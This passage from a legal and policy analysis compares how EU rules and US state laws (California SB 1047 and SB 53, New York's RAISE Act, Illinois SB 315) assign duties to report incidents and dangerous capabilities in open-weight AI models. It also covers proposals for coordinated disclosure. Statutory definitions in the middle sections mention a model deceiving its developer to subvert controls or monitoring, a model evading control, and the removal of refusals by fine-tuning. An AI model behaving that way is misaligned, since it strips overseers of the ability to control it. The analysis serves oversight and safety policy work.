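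The measures set no end date for monitoring, but the duty to protect a model's weights against theft ends once the developer publishes or securely deletes them. This suggests that monitoring is meant to continue after publication. If the lifecycle includes use by anyone, a developer might have to monitor a popular model for as long as other people host copies, even after deleting its own. A duty that ended when the developer stopped offering the model would be easier to apply, but monitoring could stop while thousands of copies were still in circulation.

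When signatories find a risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires them to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. For an open-weight model, the developer can remove its own download page and ask hosting platforms to remove theirs, but it cannot remove private copies. The Commission's power to request a recall has the same limit. The developer may also stop regularly updating the Model Report as the model ages, because the Code requires updates every six months only for a signatory's most capable models.

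A developer often releases several versions of a model, such as a base version and one trained for conversation. Signatories must describe these versions in the Model Report and explain how their risks differ. Since the versions count as one model, a developer cannot avoid its duties by giving each a new name. Under paragraph 23, a version fine-tuned by someone else does not count as part of that model, even if it differs less from the original than the developer's own next release.

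By August 2025, the signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI, all of which have released open weights. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers had not signed. Companies that do not sign still have to comply with the Act and show how they do so. The Commission warns them to expect more requests for information, including about modifications over a model's lifecycle. Older models have until August 2027 to comply, and this extra time covers their whole lifecycle. Until then, even on Orrick's reading, Meta has no incident-reporting duty for small modifications to Llama 3.1 405B.

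### Making modifiers report through the licence

A contract can require modifiers to inform the original developer if the law does not. Orrick recommends that providers require licensees to report modifications promptly, supply documentation and allow audits. It also suggests limiting the kinds of modification allowed and having licensees promise to cover any fine the provider incurs because of their breach. These terms are ordinary in a commercial contract between two companies, but a developer that includes them in an open-weight licence could lose the open-source exemption from the Act's documentation duties.

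To qualify for the exemption, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. In paragraph 81, the European Commission says that people must be free to modify it without payment "or other restrictions". A licence that requires people to report every fine-tuning run or submit to audits would probably fail this test.

A narrower clause that required people to report only serious dangerous capabilities might be acceptable. The Commission allows safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate unfairly. It also allows licences that require people to share their modifications on the same terms. A narrow reporting clause would interfere less with ordinary modification than either of these. But it would not restrict a use, so it does not clearly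 fall within the safety exception, and none of the Commission's examples is a reporting clause.

If people must provide personal data to use or modify a model, the Commission treats this like charging for the model, unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial gain. A developer that requires modifiers to register their names and email addresses so that it can collect reports would therefore have to not use that information for sales.

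Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and do not qualify for the exemption. They therefore lose nothing under the Act by adding a reporting clause, though some users may avoid a model with a more restrictive licence. A developer of a smaller model could lose its exemption by adding the clause, and it has no incident-reporting duty that the information would help it meet. In either case, users would report to the developer, not to an authority, and the clause is hard to enforce against someone who uploads a model anonymously.

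### How California's SB 1047 treated derivatives

California came close to making original developers legally responsible for what others might do with their models. The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have applied to "covered models", initially defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

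Below that line, the bill's main category was the "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies. On the usual reading, which thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* also adopts, a fine-tuned copy remained a derivative unless the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations.

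The final wording was narrower. A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $10 million pays for 10^25, so the definition covered fine-tuning between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations but left out anything cheaper. A run of 10^20 operations, enough for a small team's project, would cost about $100, and the resulting model would be neither a covered model nor, on a literal reading, a derivative.

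This was probably a drafting mistake. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, describes a definition with no cost condition for fine-tuned derivatives. The $10 million condition made sense for deciding when a modifier became a developer, but the drafters seem to have repeated it where it did not belong. Developers would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning before release, because they had to explain how their tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning at any cost and the removal of safeguards.

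The bill's duties before release also covered derivatives that other people would control. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if either posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer of an open-weight model therefore had to consider what other people might do with the weights.

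The duty to report incidents was narrower. The bill gave developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident affecting the covered model or "any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". Even an unmodified copy was a derivative, so an incident involving a copy that someone else controlled could fall outside the duty. The developer might still have had to report it if it also affected the original model, for example by exposing a critical failure in controls meant to prevent modification. The bill did not explain when an incident involving one copy counted as affecting the original model.

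In another respect, the incident duty was broader than the EU's. It covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm resulted. The event had to be one of four kinds: autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, theft or misuse of the weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use to cause or enable critical harm. A dangerous capability found in an authorised test would not by itself have been an incident.

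The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A licence could still have required modifiers to report what they found, but it could not have made them pay the developer's fines, an arrangement Orrick suggested.

### Objections from open-source developers

Open-source developers feared that SB 1047 would force companies to build a remote off switch into every model they released. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that a developer would need to be able to shut down only the models it controlled. According to its summary, the June draft applied that limit to derivatives but did not expressly apply it to the covered model. The final bill applied the limit to both.

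A harder objection is that no developer can predict everything strangers will do with its weights. Supporters could answer that the bill required only reasonable care. Courts would have considered how well a developer had tested its model and compared its precautions with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed.

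That answer still leaves a problem for open-weight developers. A company that keeps its model closed can point to its monitoring and the accounts it has banned, but one that publishes weights has to rely mostly on what it did before release. If cheap fine-tuning could make a model materially useful for a mass-casualty attack, reasonable care might mean never publishing the weights. People who think the public should have access to the most capable models will see this as a ban on open release, while supporters of the bill wanted it to stop such releases.

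The committee also stressed that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, so it would not burden start-ups directly. But small firms and academics depend on large developers choosing to publish weights. Williams and colleagues warn that duties on original developers could lead them to restrict modifications too much, which would stifle innovation and strengthen the largest companies.

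### Which duties work for open weights

Williams and colleagues compare seven kinds of duty that lawmakers could place on original developers to reduce the risks of later modification. Three depend on the developer controlling access: vetting customers before they can modify the model, restricting what they can change, and monitoring their fine-tuning. For example, a developer might have to block fine-tuning above 10% of the original training compute, or do extra checks before allowing it. None of the three works once people can download the weights and train them on their own machines.

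The other four can apply before or at release. A developer can test what fine-tuning brings out, and it can leave a "buffer", a stricter safety margin that allows for likely modifications. It can state in the licence which modifications are dangerous, and it can give modifiers information about the model's capabilities and limits. Williams and colleagues recommend that any safety regulation of original developers require them to consider later modifications in their risk assessments. They caution that many of the duties they list would be impractical for open models.

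They suggest a report to a regulator for only one of the seven, monitoring. In their example, the developer monitors modifications made through its API and, if any break the rules, reports them, revokes the modifier's access, or does both. The original developer's duty to report is therefore easiest to apply to closed models, where the developer can also cut off access.

Their other main concern is that a regulator with power only over original developers could not act directly against a dangerous modification. A developer might set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company is not allowed to do. They therefore propose keeping duties on original developers and adding some for modifiers if the evidence of harm justifies it. The modifiers' duties would apply only when the original model is already regulated and the modifier either knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards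 or has other reason to believe the risk may be unacceptable. The modifier would have to register with an authority, describe the change, and show that the risk is acceptable or that it has taken effective measures to reduce it. A team that deliberately removed a regulated model's refusals would have to register even if the fine-tuning cost only $100.

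## Only those who train the largest models report: California, New York and Illinois

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois meant to exempt small teams like that one. Their laws on "frontier" models, roughly the most advanced ones, require incident reports only from those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes all three as using the same core template, so most of what follows about California's wording also applies in the other two states.

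### The case for a narrow duty

Supporters of a narrow duty value the certainty it gives companies. A company can estimate the compute of a training run from its plans, so it knows before it starts whether it will have duties, but it can't know in advance everything the finished model will be able to do. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) makes such certainty a criterion for any future change to its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies to it, how simple the question is to answer, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

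Supporters also want the duty to fall on companies that can afford it. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires specialist staff, and reporting to a state agency within days requires lawyers. A company that can pay to train a model with 10^26 operations can usually pay for both. SB 53's findings call for legislation that alerts the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

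The same threshold excludes most hobbyists and academics, so a student can publish a fine-tuned model without first getting legal advice, and state officials don't have to sort through thousands of reports about harmless models. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

These arguments depend on the assumption that the most dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reasoned similarly that progress in AI comes mostly from using more resources for training, so the frontier models at any given time are generally the ones that needed the most compute. But the Legislature accepted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic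 risks in future, and that the state may then need another law.

Some technology groups thought even this went too far. The committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while Anthropic, which would have duties under the bill, supported it.

### Who has duties in California

SB 53 defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model that its developer trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute to train it. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

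All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. They must also publish a short transparency report whenever they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large frontier developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in that report and publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

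Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but the Act sets no fine if it fails to.

Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. A large frontier developer that has assessed its model and knows it can help with a biological weapon would therefore have to summarise that assessment in a public report when it releases the weights. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring disclosure of a dangerous capability. If someone discovers the capability a month after release, the developer does not have to update the report unless it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

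A large frontier developer could create a stronger duty for itself, because it must comply with its own framework or face a penalty. If a developer promised in its framework to tell the state about dangerous capabilities that outsiders find in its released models, the Attorney General could enforce that promise. The Act does not require developers to make such a promise.

### Does fine-tuning a frontier model create a frontier developer?

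The definition of a frontier model counts the compute used for the original training run, any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. It does not specify whether the original run counts when someone else carried it out.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a small team fine-tunes them with 10^20. If the rule counts cumulative compute, the team has trained a frontier model, because the total used to make its version exceeds 10^26. It would then have to publish a transparency report with the model and report critical safety incidents. If the rule counts only the compute that each person used, the team is not a frontier developer, because it used a millionth of the required amount.

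The Act's wording supports the cumulative reading. The total "shall include" the original training run, with no condition on who performed it. The modifications apply to "a preceding foundation model" rather than "its preceding foundation model". Courts must also construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. Some commentators lean the same way, although none of them discusses a small modifier of someone else's model. *California's SB 53*, from the US policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, describes the total as cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies that "train or substantially modify" large models to prepare for SB 53. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) refers to modifications "applied to the model" without saying who applies them.

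The definition of a frontier developer supports counting only the person's own compute. It refers to the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and the small team has used almost none. Under the cumulative reading, that phrase would add nothing to the requirement that a frontier developer train a frontier model, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make words redundant. The counting rule also refers to modifications "the developer applies", which suggests one developer building on its own earlier work. The rule would then prevent a company from treating its initial training and its later reinforcement learning as separate runs that each fall below the threshold.

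The cumulative reading can be defended, although it strains ordinary English by treating the original company's compute as something the small team "has used". The definition of a frontier developer requires enough compute to meet the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those specifications include the rule that counts the original run. On this reading, the words "has used, or intends to use" would still serve a purpose, because they bring in developers whose training has not finished.

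The Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, which also supports counting only a person's own compute. A rule that imposed duties on anyone who spent $100 on fine-tuning would burden those companies. When California legislators wanted SB 1047 to cover people who modify existing models, they set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, and SB 53 contains nothing similar. Counting only a person's own compute is therefore the better reading, though a court could disagree.

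Companies could avoid the law by splitting a model's training between them. One company could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and pass it to another, which adds 5 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used 10^26 itself. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenues together when deciding whether a frontier developer is large, but it doesn't add their compute together. New York and Illinois reduce this problem by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so two subsidiaries following a common plan could count as one developer. An unrelated company that downloads the weights would still count separately, because it would not be acting in concert with the original developer.

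The cumulative reading might also exclude minor fine-tuning, since the phrase "other material modifications" implies that fine-tuning counts only when it is material. A team that only taught the model a new output format might therefore not be covered, though one that removed the model's refusals probably would be. Even that second team would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to report, because it would not have $500 million in revenue.

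### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

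A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's activities will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or engaging in a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The Act requires both the scale of harm and one of these kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary presents them as alternatives.

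A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore exclude a risk if a textbook contains the same instructions, but not if only a rival's chatbot gives them.

The list fits closed models better than open ones. Anyone who downloads open weights under a licence that allows modification is authorised to access and alter them, so unauthorised access will rarely apply. A developer usually can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer, and the model has no developer controls to subvert. Loss of control could still apply, although the Act doesn't explain who must have lost control when the developer gave it up deliberately. Catastrophic harm is therefore the clearest case for an open-weight model, but by then more than 50 people may have been killed or seriously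 injured.

A capability that outsiders merely demonstrate is not on the list. If a university laboratory shows that a released frontier model can plan an attack on a power grid, but no attack has taken place, the developer has no critical safety incident to report, even if it agrees with the finding and thinks an attack is likely.

### Deadlines, and whose model an altered copy is

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither requirement covers a danger that has not yet led to an incident. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but do not have to.

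The 15-day duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", meaning the developer's own. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no separate category for derivatives, so courts would have to decide when an altered copy still belongs to the original developer. An unaltered copy is more clearly covered, because the weights are the developer's and nothing in the duty requires the developer to control the machine on which the copy runs.

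An incident can pertain to the original model even if a modified version did the damage, so a court might not need to settle whose model an altered copy is. Suppose criminals remove the refusals from a released frontier model and use it to build a weapon that kills 60 people. The developer deployed the original by making it available for modification, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers a deployment that materially contributes to such deaths. If most of the expertise came from the original weights, the developer should probably report. This argument weakens as the modifier contributes more, and it would be hard to sustain if the modifier had added the dangerous knowledge.

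The opposing argument is that "its frontier models" must exclude some models, most obviously those that other people have altered. The counting rule's reference to modifications "the developer applies" also suggests that the Act refers to the developer's own versions. A cautious developer would report anyway. The Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so reporting is less risky for the company than a public announcement would be.

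In either case, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It does not require them to search for harm done with copies that other people run, so a developer that never learns its weights were involved does not have to report.

The duty to report does not cover models below the threshold, even when a frontier developer releases them. OpenAI, for example, trains some of the world's largest models, but its open-weight gpt-oss-120b is far below the threshold. If criminals used gpt-oss-120b to cause mass casualties, SB 53 would encourage but not require OpenAI to report the incident. The Act does not encourage those who modify models to report, unless they are also frontier developers.

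### How SB 53 became narrower

Earlier versions of SB 53 came closer to a duty to report dangerous capabilities. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the changes legislators made to answer opponents. They folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

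That last change matters for open weights. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks successive versions of the bill, shows that an earlier version would have required large developers to publish protocols for testing their foundation models, and defined those models without a compute threshold. Under that version, OpenAI, as a large developer, might have had duties for gpt-oss-120b regardless of how much compute the model took to train.

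The same version would have let the Attorney General periodically update the definition of a foundation model, and would have required annual independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the audits and replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If a widely used open-weight model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, the state would now need a new law to impose a duty on its developer.

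Compared with SB 1047, SB 53 also lengthens the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days and drops the shutdown requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

### New York's two versions

New York passed a broader law and then replaced most of it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. The changes she had negotiated became law on 27 March 2026.

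The 2025 version applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million pays for about 5 × 10^24, roughly the compute used for gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2.5. The threshold for distilled models was therefore about a twentieth of the main one.

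The distillation clause would have changed which models companies reported on more than which companies had to report. The 2025 version placed its duties on "large developers", which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as companies that had spent at least $100 million on compute. A small firm that distilled a frontier model for $6 million would not have had to report, even though its own model would have counted as a frontier model. A laboratory that had spent $100 million would have had to report on its distilled models too.

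Its definition of a reportable event was also broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that a "safety incident" included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as autonomous behaviour that no user had requested or unauthorised access to the weights, so a company could have had to report a near miss. It is less clear whether a successful test by outsiders would have counted, because a test allowed by the licence need not involve unauthorised access or unrequested behaviour.

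The amended text removed all of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the 2025 article with one that uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a critical safety incident, almost word for word. The clause on distillation is gone, so a model distilled from a frontier model now counts as one only if its own training took more than 10^26 operations. A court could decide to add the teacher's compute, but nothing in the definition suggests this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the amendment also replaced the compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue.

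New York kept a shorter deadline. A frontier developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that suspects an incident but has not confirmed it may have to report in New York first. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

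The new office can also make rules, and the Act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power to ask frontier developers about dangerous capabilities that outsiders have found in their models. Using it against modifiers who are not frontier developers would be harder to justify, because the rules must implement the Act, which gives those modifiers no duties.

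### Illinois and the three laws compared

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident match California's. A developer must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the incident has occurred.

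The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. Because it omits the phrase "the person has used, or intends to use", the best textual argument for counting only a modifier's own compute is weaker here. The ordinary meaning still favours counting only that compute, because someone who fine-tunes with 10^20 operations does not train a model using 10^26. But a court could more easily adopt the cumulative reading in Illinois than in California or New York.

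Illinois is also the first of the three states to require independent audits. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to look for incidents that the company failed to report.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
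|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 operations) | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 operations) | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 operations) |
| Reportable events | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
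| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Incidents with smaller models | Frontier developers may report voluntarily | No provision | Frontier developers may report voluntarily |
| Maximum penalty (large frontier developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

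A company can have duties under these laws without an office in any of the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. New York's Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which would include a foreign model that New Yorkers download.

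### Are any open-weight models above the line?

These laws can apply to an open-weight model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models currently exceed that threshold, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those figures do not separate open-weight models from closed ones.

The best-known open-weight models with compute estimates are all below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B comes closest, at about 38% of it, while gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B are each at about 5% or 6%. Newer models may have used more, but using only some of a model's parameters for each token keeps the total down. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^25. It would need about ten times as many tokens to reach the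 threshold.

The most likely exception is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI has estimated that training it took several times 10^26 operations. Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would publish the weights in about six months, but a release remains unconfirmed. If xAI publishes them, it will have reporting duties for Grok 3 however courts read the fine-tuning clause, because it did the original training.

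The dispute over small modifiers is mostly theoretical while no open-weight model exceeds the threshold. Under the cumulative reading, a modifier could still exceed it by adding enough compute to a smaller model, but for Llama 3.1 405B that would take another 6.2 × 10^25 operations, or about 26 trillion tokens of further training, well beyond what Meta used to train it. Once someone publishes an open-weight model above 10^26 operations, everyone who materially fine-tunes it would have duties under the cumulative reading, but almost none of them would under the own-compute reading.

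### Federal law and California's yearly review

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order does not repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

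When Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, he said Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. A federal executive order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute threshold for the models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring. A voluntary regime would not normally override a state's mandatory reporting duty, because a company can comply with both.

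The state laws also provide for a federal reporting rule that does not override them. California and New York may designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own incident rules. A developer that declares it will follow that standard then meets its state duty by doing so. Illinois must designate such standards, but only if they also require equivalent independent audits. A federal rule without audits might therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

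California's definitions could change sooner. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, though the Legislature doesn't have to follow its advice. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and it should align the definitions with federal ones where that fits the Act's purposes.

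The review is unlikely to extend the law to smaller open-weight models. Its stated aim is to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so as training runs grow, the department may have more reason to raise the threshold than to lower it. The department also has to favour definitions that are simple, predictable and easy for outsiders to verify, which makes compute more attractive than a test of what a model can do. The Act does not ask the department to review the list of critical safety incidents, so even with a lower threshold, developers would not have to report a capability that had only been demonstrated.

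## Whoever finds the capability reports

Much of what the public knows about GLM-5.3's hacking ability comes from organisations that did not train it. CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular tested the model, but none is its provider under the AI Act or its developer under the US state laws. CAISI is a government body, so one authority knew about its results at once. Anthropic and Irregular published what they found, though neither the AI Act nor the state laws would have required them to tell anyone.

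One answer is to require whoever finds a dangerous capability to report it to an authority. This would avoid most of the disputes in the EU and US laws, because the duty would not depend on how much compute a modifier used, whose model an altered copy is, or whether the original developer is in China. But the finder could be a student, a company that hosts files or a government laboratory, and a duty that suits one may not suit the others. So far, the reporting channels open to outside finders are voluntary, and most cover something narrower than dangerous capabilities.

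### California's public channel

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the channel for reporting critical safety incidents under SB 53. Reporting is voluntary for members of the public. Both they and frontier developers can file confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, requires a report to include four things: the date of the incident, a short description, whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident. A researcher who has only demonstrated a capability would struggle to show that it qualifies, because almost every type of incident listed in the statute requires actual harm. The list also covers only frontier models, and gpt-oss-120b is not one. Someone who fine-tunes it and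 gets competent help with a biological weapon could still fill in the form, but the finding would not be a critical safety incident.

The Office must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. It can pass reports of critical safety incidents to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to security and trade secrets.

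SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if the danger has not yet caused harm. It may therefore cover an employee who reports that released weights are dangerous, but it does not cover an outside researcher with the same evidence.

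### Proposals for coordinated disclosure

Researchers who want a better reporting channel usually start with how software flaws are reported. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the developer privately, the developer fixes it, and the finder then publishes the finding. If the flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all the developers.

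Reporting is less orderly in AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Many of the AI researchers interviewed for the paper did not know which channels existed. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to tell third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents. This may help researchers find those channels, but it does not address the lack of anonymous reporting or the differences between forms.

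A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also defeat those of competing models. Such shared flaws are especially awkward to report because the finder has to contact each company separately, using a different form each time. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass these reports on to competitors, so if the finder tells only one company, the others may stay exposed.

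FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting flaws in AI models. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and then sees only the questions that apply. Six fields are compulsory. The finder can download the report or choose developers, security agencies and databases to send it to, and the software suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. The form covers hazards as well as incidents, so a finder can report a capability that has harmed nobody. One of the lead authors works for Hugging Face, and several of the organisations that helped with the design have agreed to receive reports.

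*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar system in which organisations subscribe to tags. Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency to any report relevant to cybersecurity. This could work well for open-weight models, because people who had modified Llama could learn about problems in the original weights if they chose to subscribe to its tag. Longpre and colleagues do not address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which they leave for future work. They also describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, and it does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

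Private disclosure gives a software manufacturer time to repair its product, but nobody can repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The report therefore has to reach someone who can protect the likely targets.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, is a closer fit for open-weight models. It covers capabilities rather than flaws, and proposes that the US government appoint a coordinator to receive evidence of them. Reports could come from developers, contracted evaluators, independent researchers and government laboratories. The coordinator would check each report and send the important ones to "defenders", such as the agency responsible for cybersecurity or the companies that make DNA to order.

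In one of its scenarios, academics fine-tune a biological design tool, add scaffolding, and find that it can help design dangerous viruses. They tell the developer, which may be legally required to tell the coordinator. If the developer doesn't, the academics can do so themselves. Government laboratories then confirm the result, the developer restricts access to the tool, and DNA companies look for ways to screen orders without relying on resemblance to known pathogens. The academics make their discovery before the weights are released. If the weights had already been public, restricting access would have achieved little, but better screening would still have helped.

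Even this proposal recommends reporting requirements only for developers. It would give others who find dangerous capabilities a protected way to report them and, in some cases, an incentive to do so. Part of its legal basis was Executive Order 14110, which required companies to send the government certain test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Hosting platforms

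A platform such as Hugging Face may hear about a dangerous model before any authority does, because people find the file there. But the European Commission treats the company that develops and uploads a model as its provider, not the repository that hosts it.

Treating hosts as providers would also be impractical, because they would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data for every model that users uploaded. But because hosts are not providers, a host that learns of a dangerous capability has no duty to report it under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The guidelines do not cover other EU laws, which may impose their own duties.

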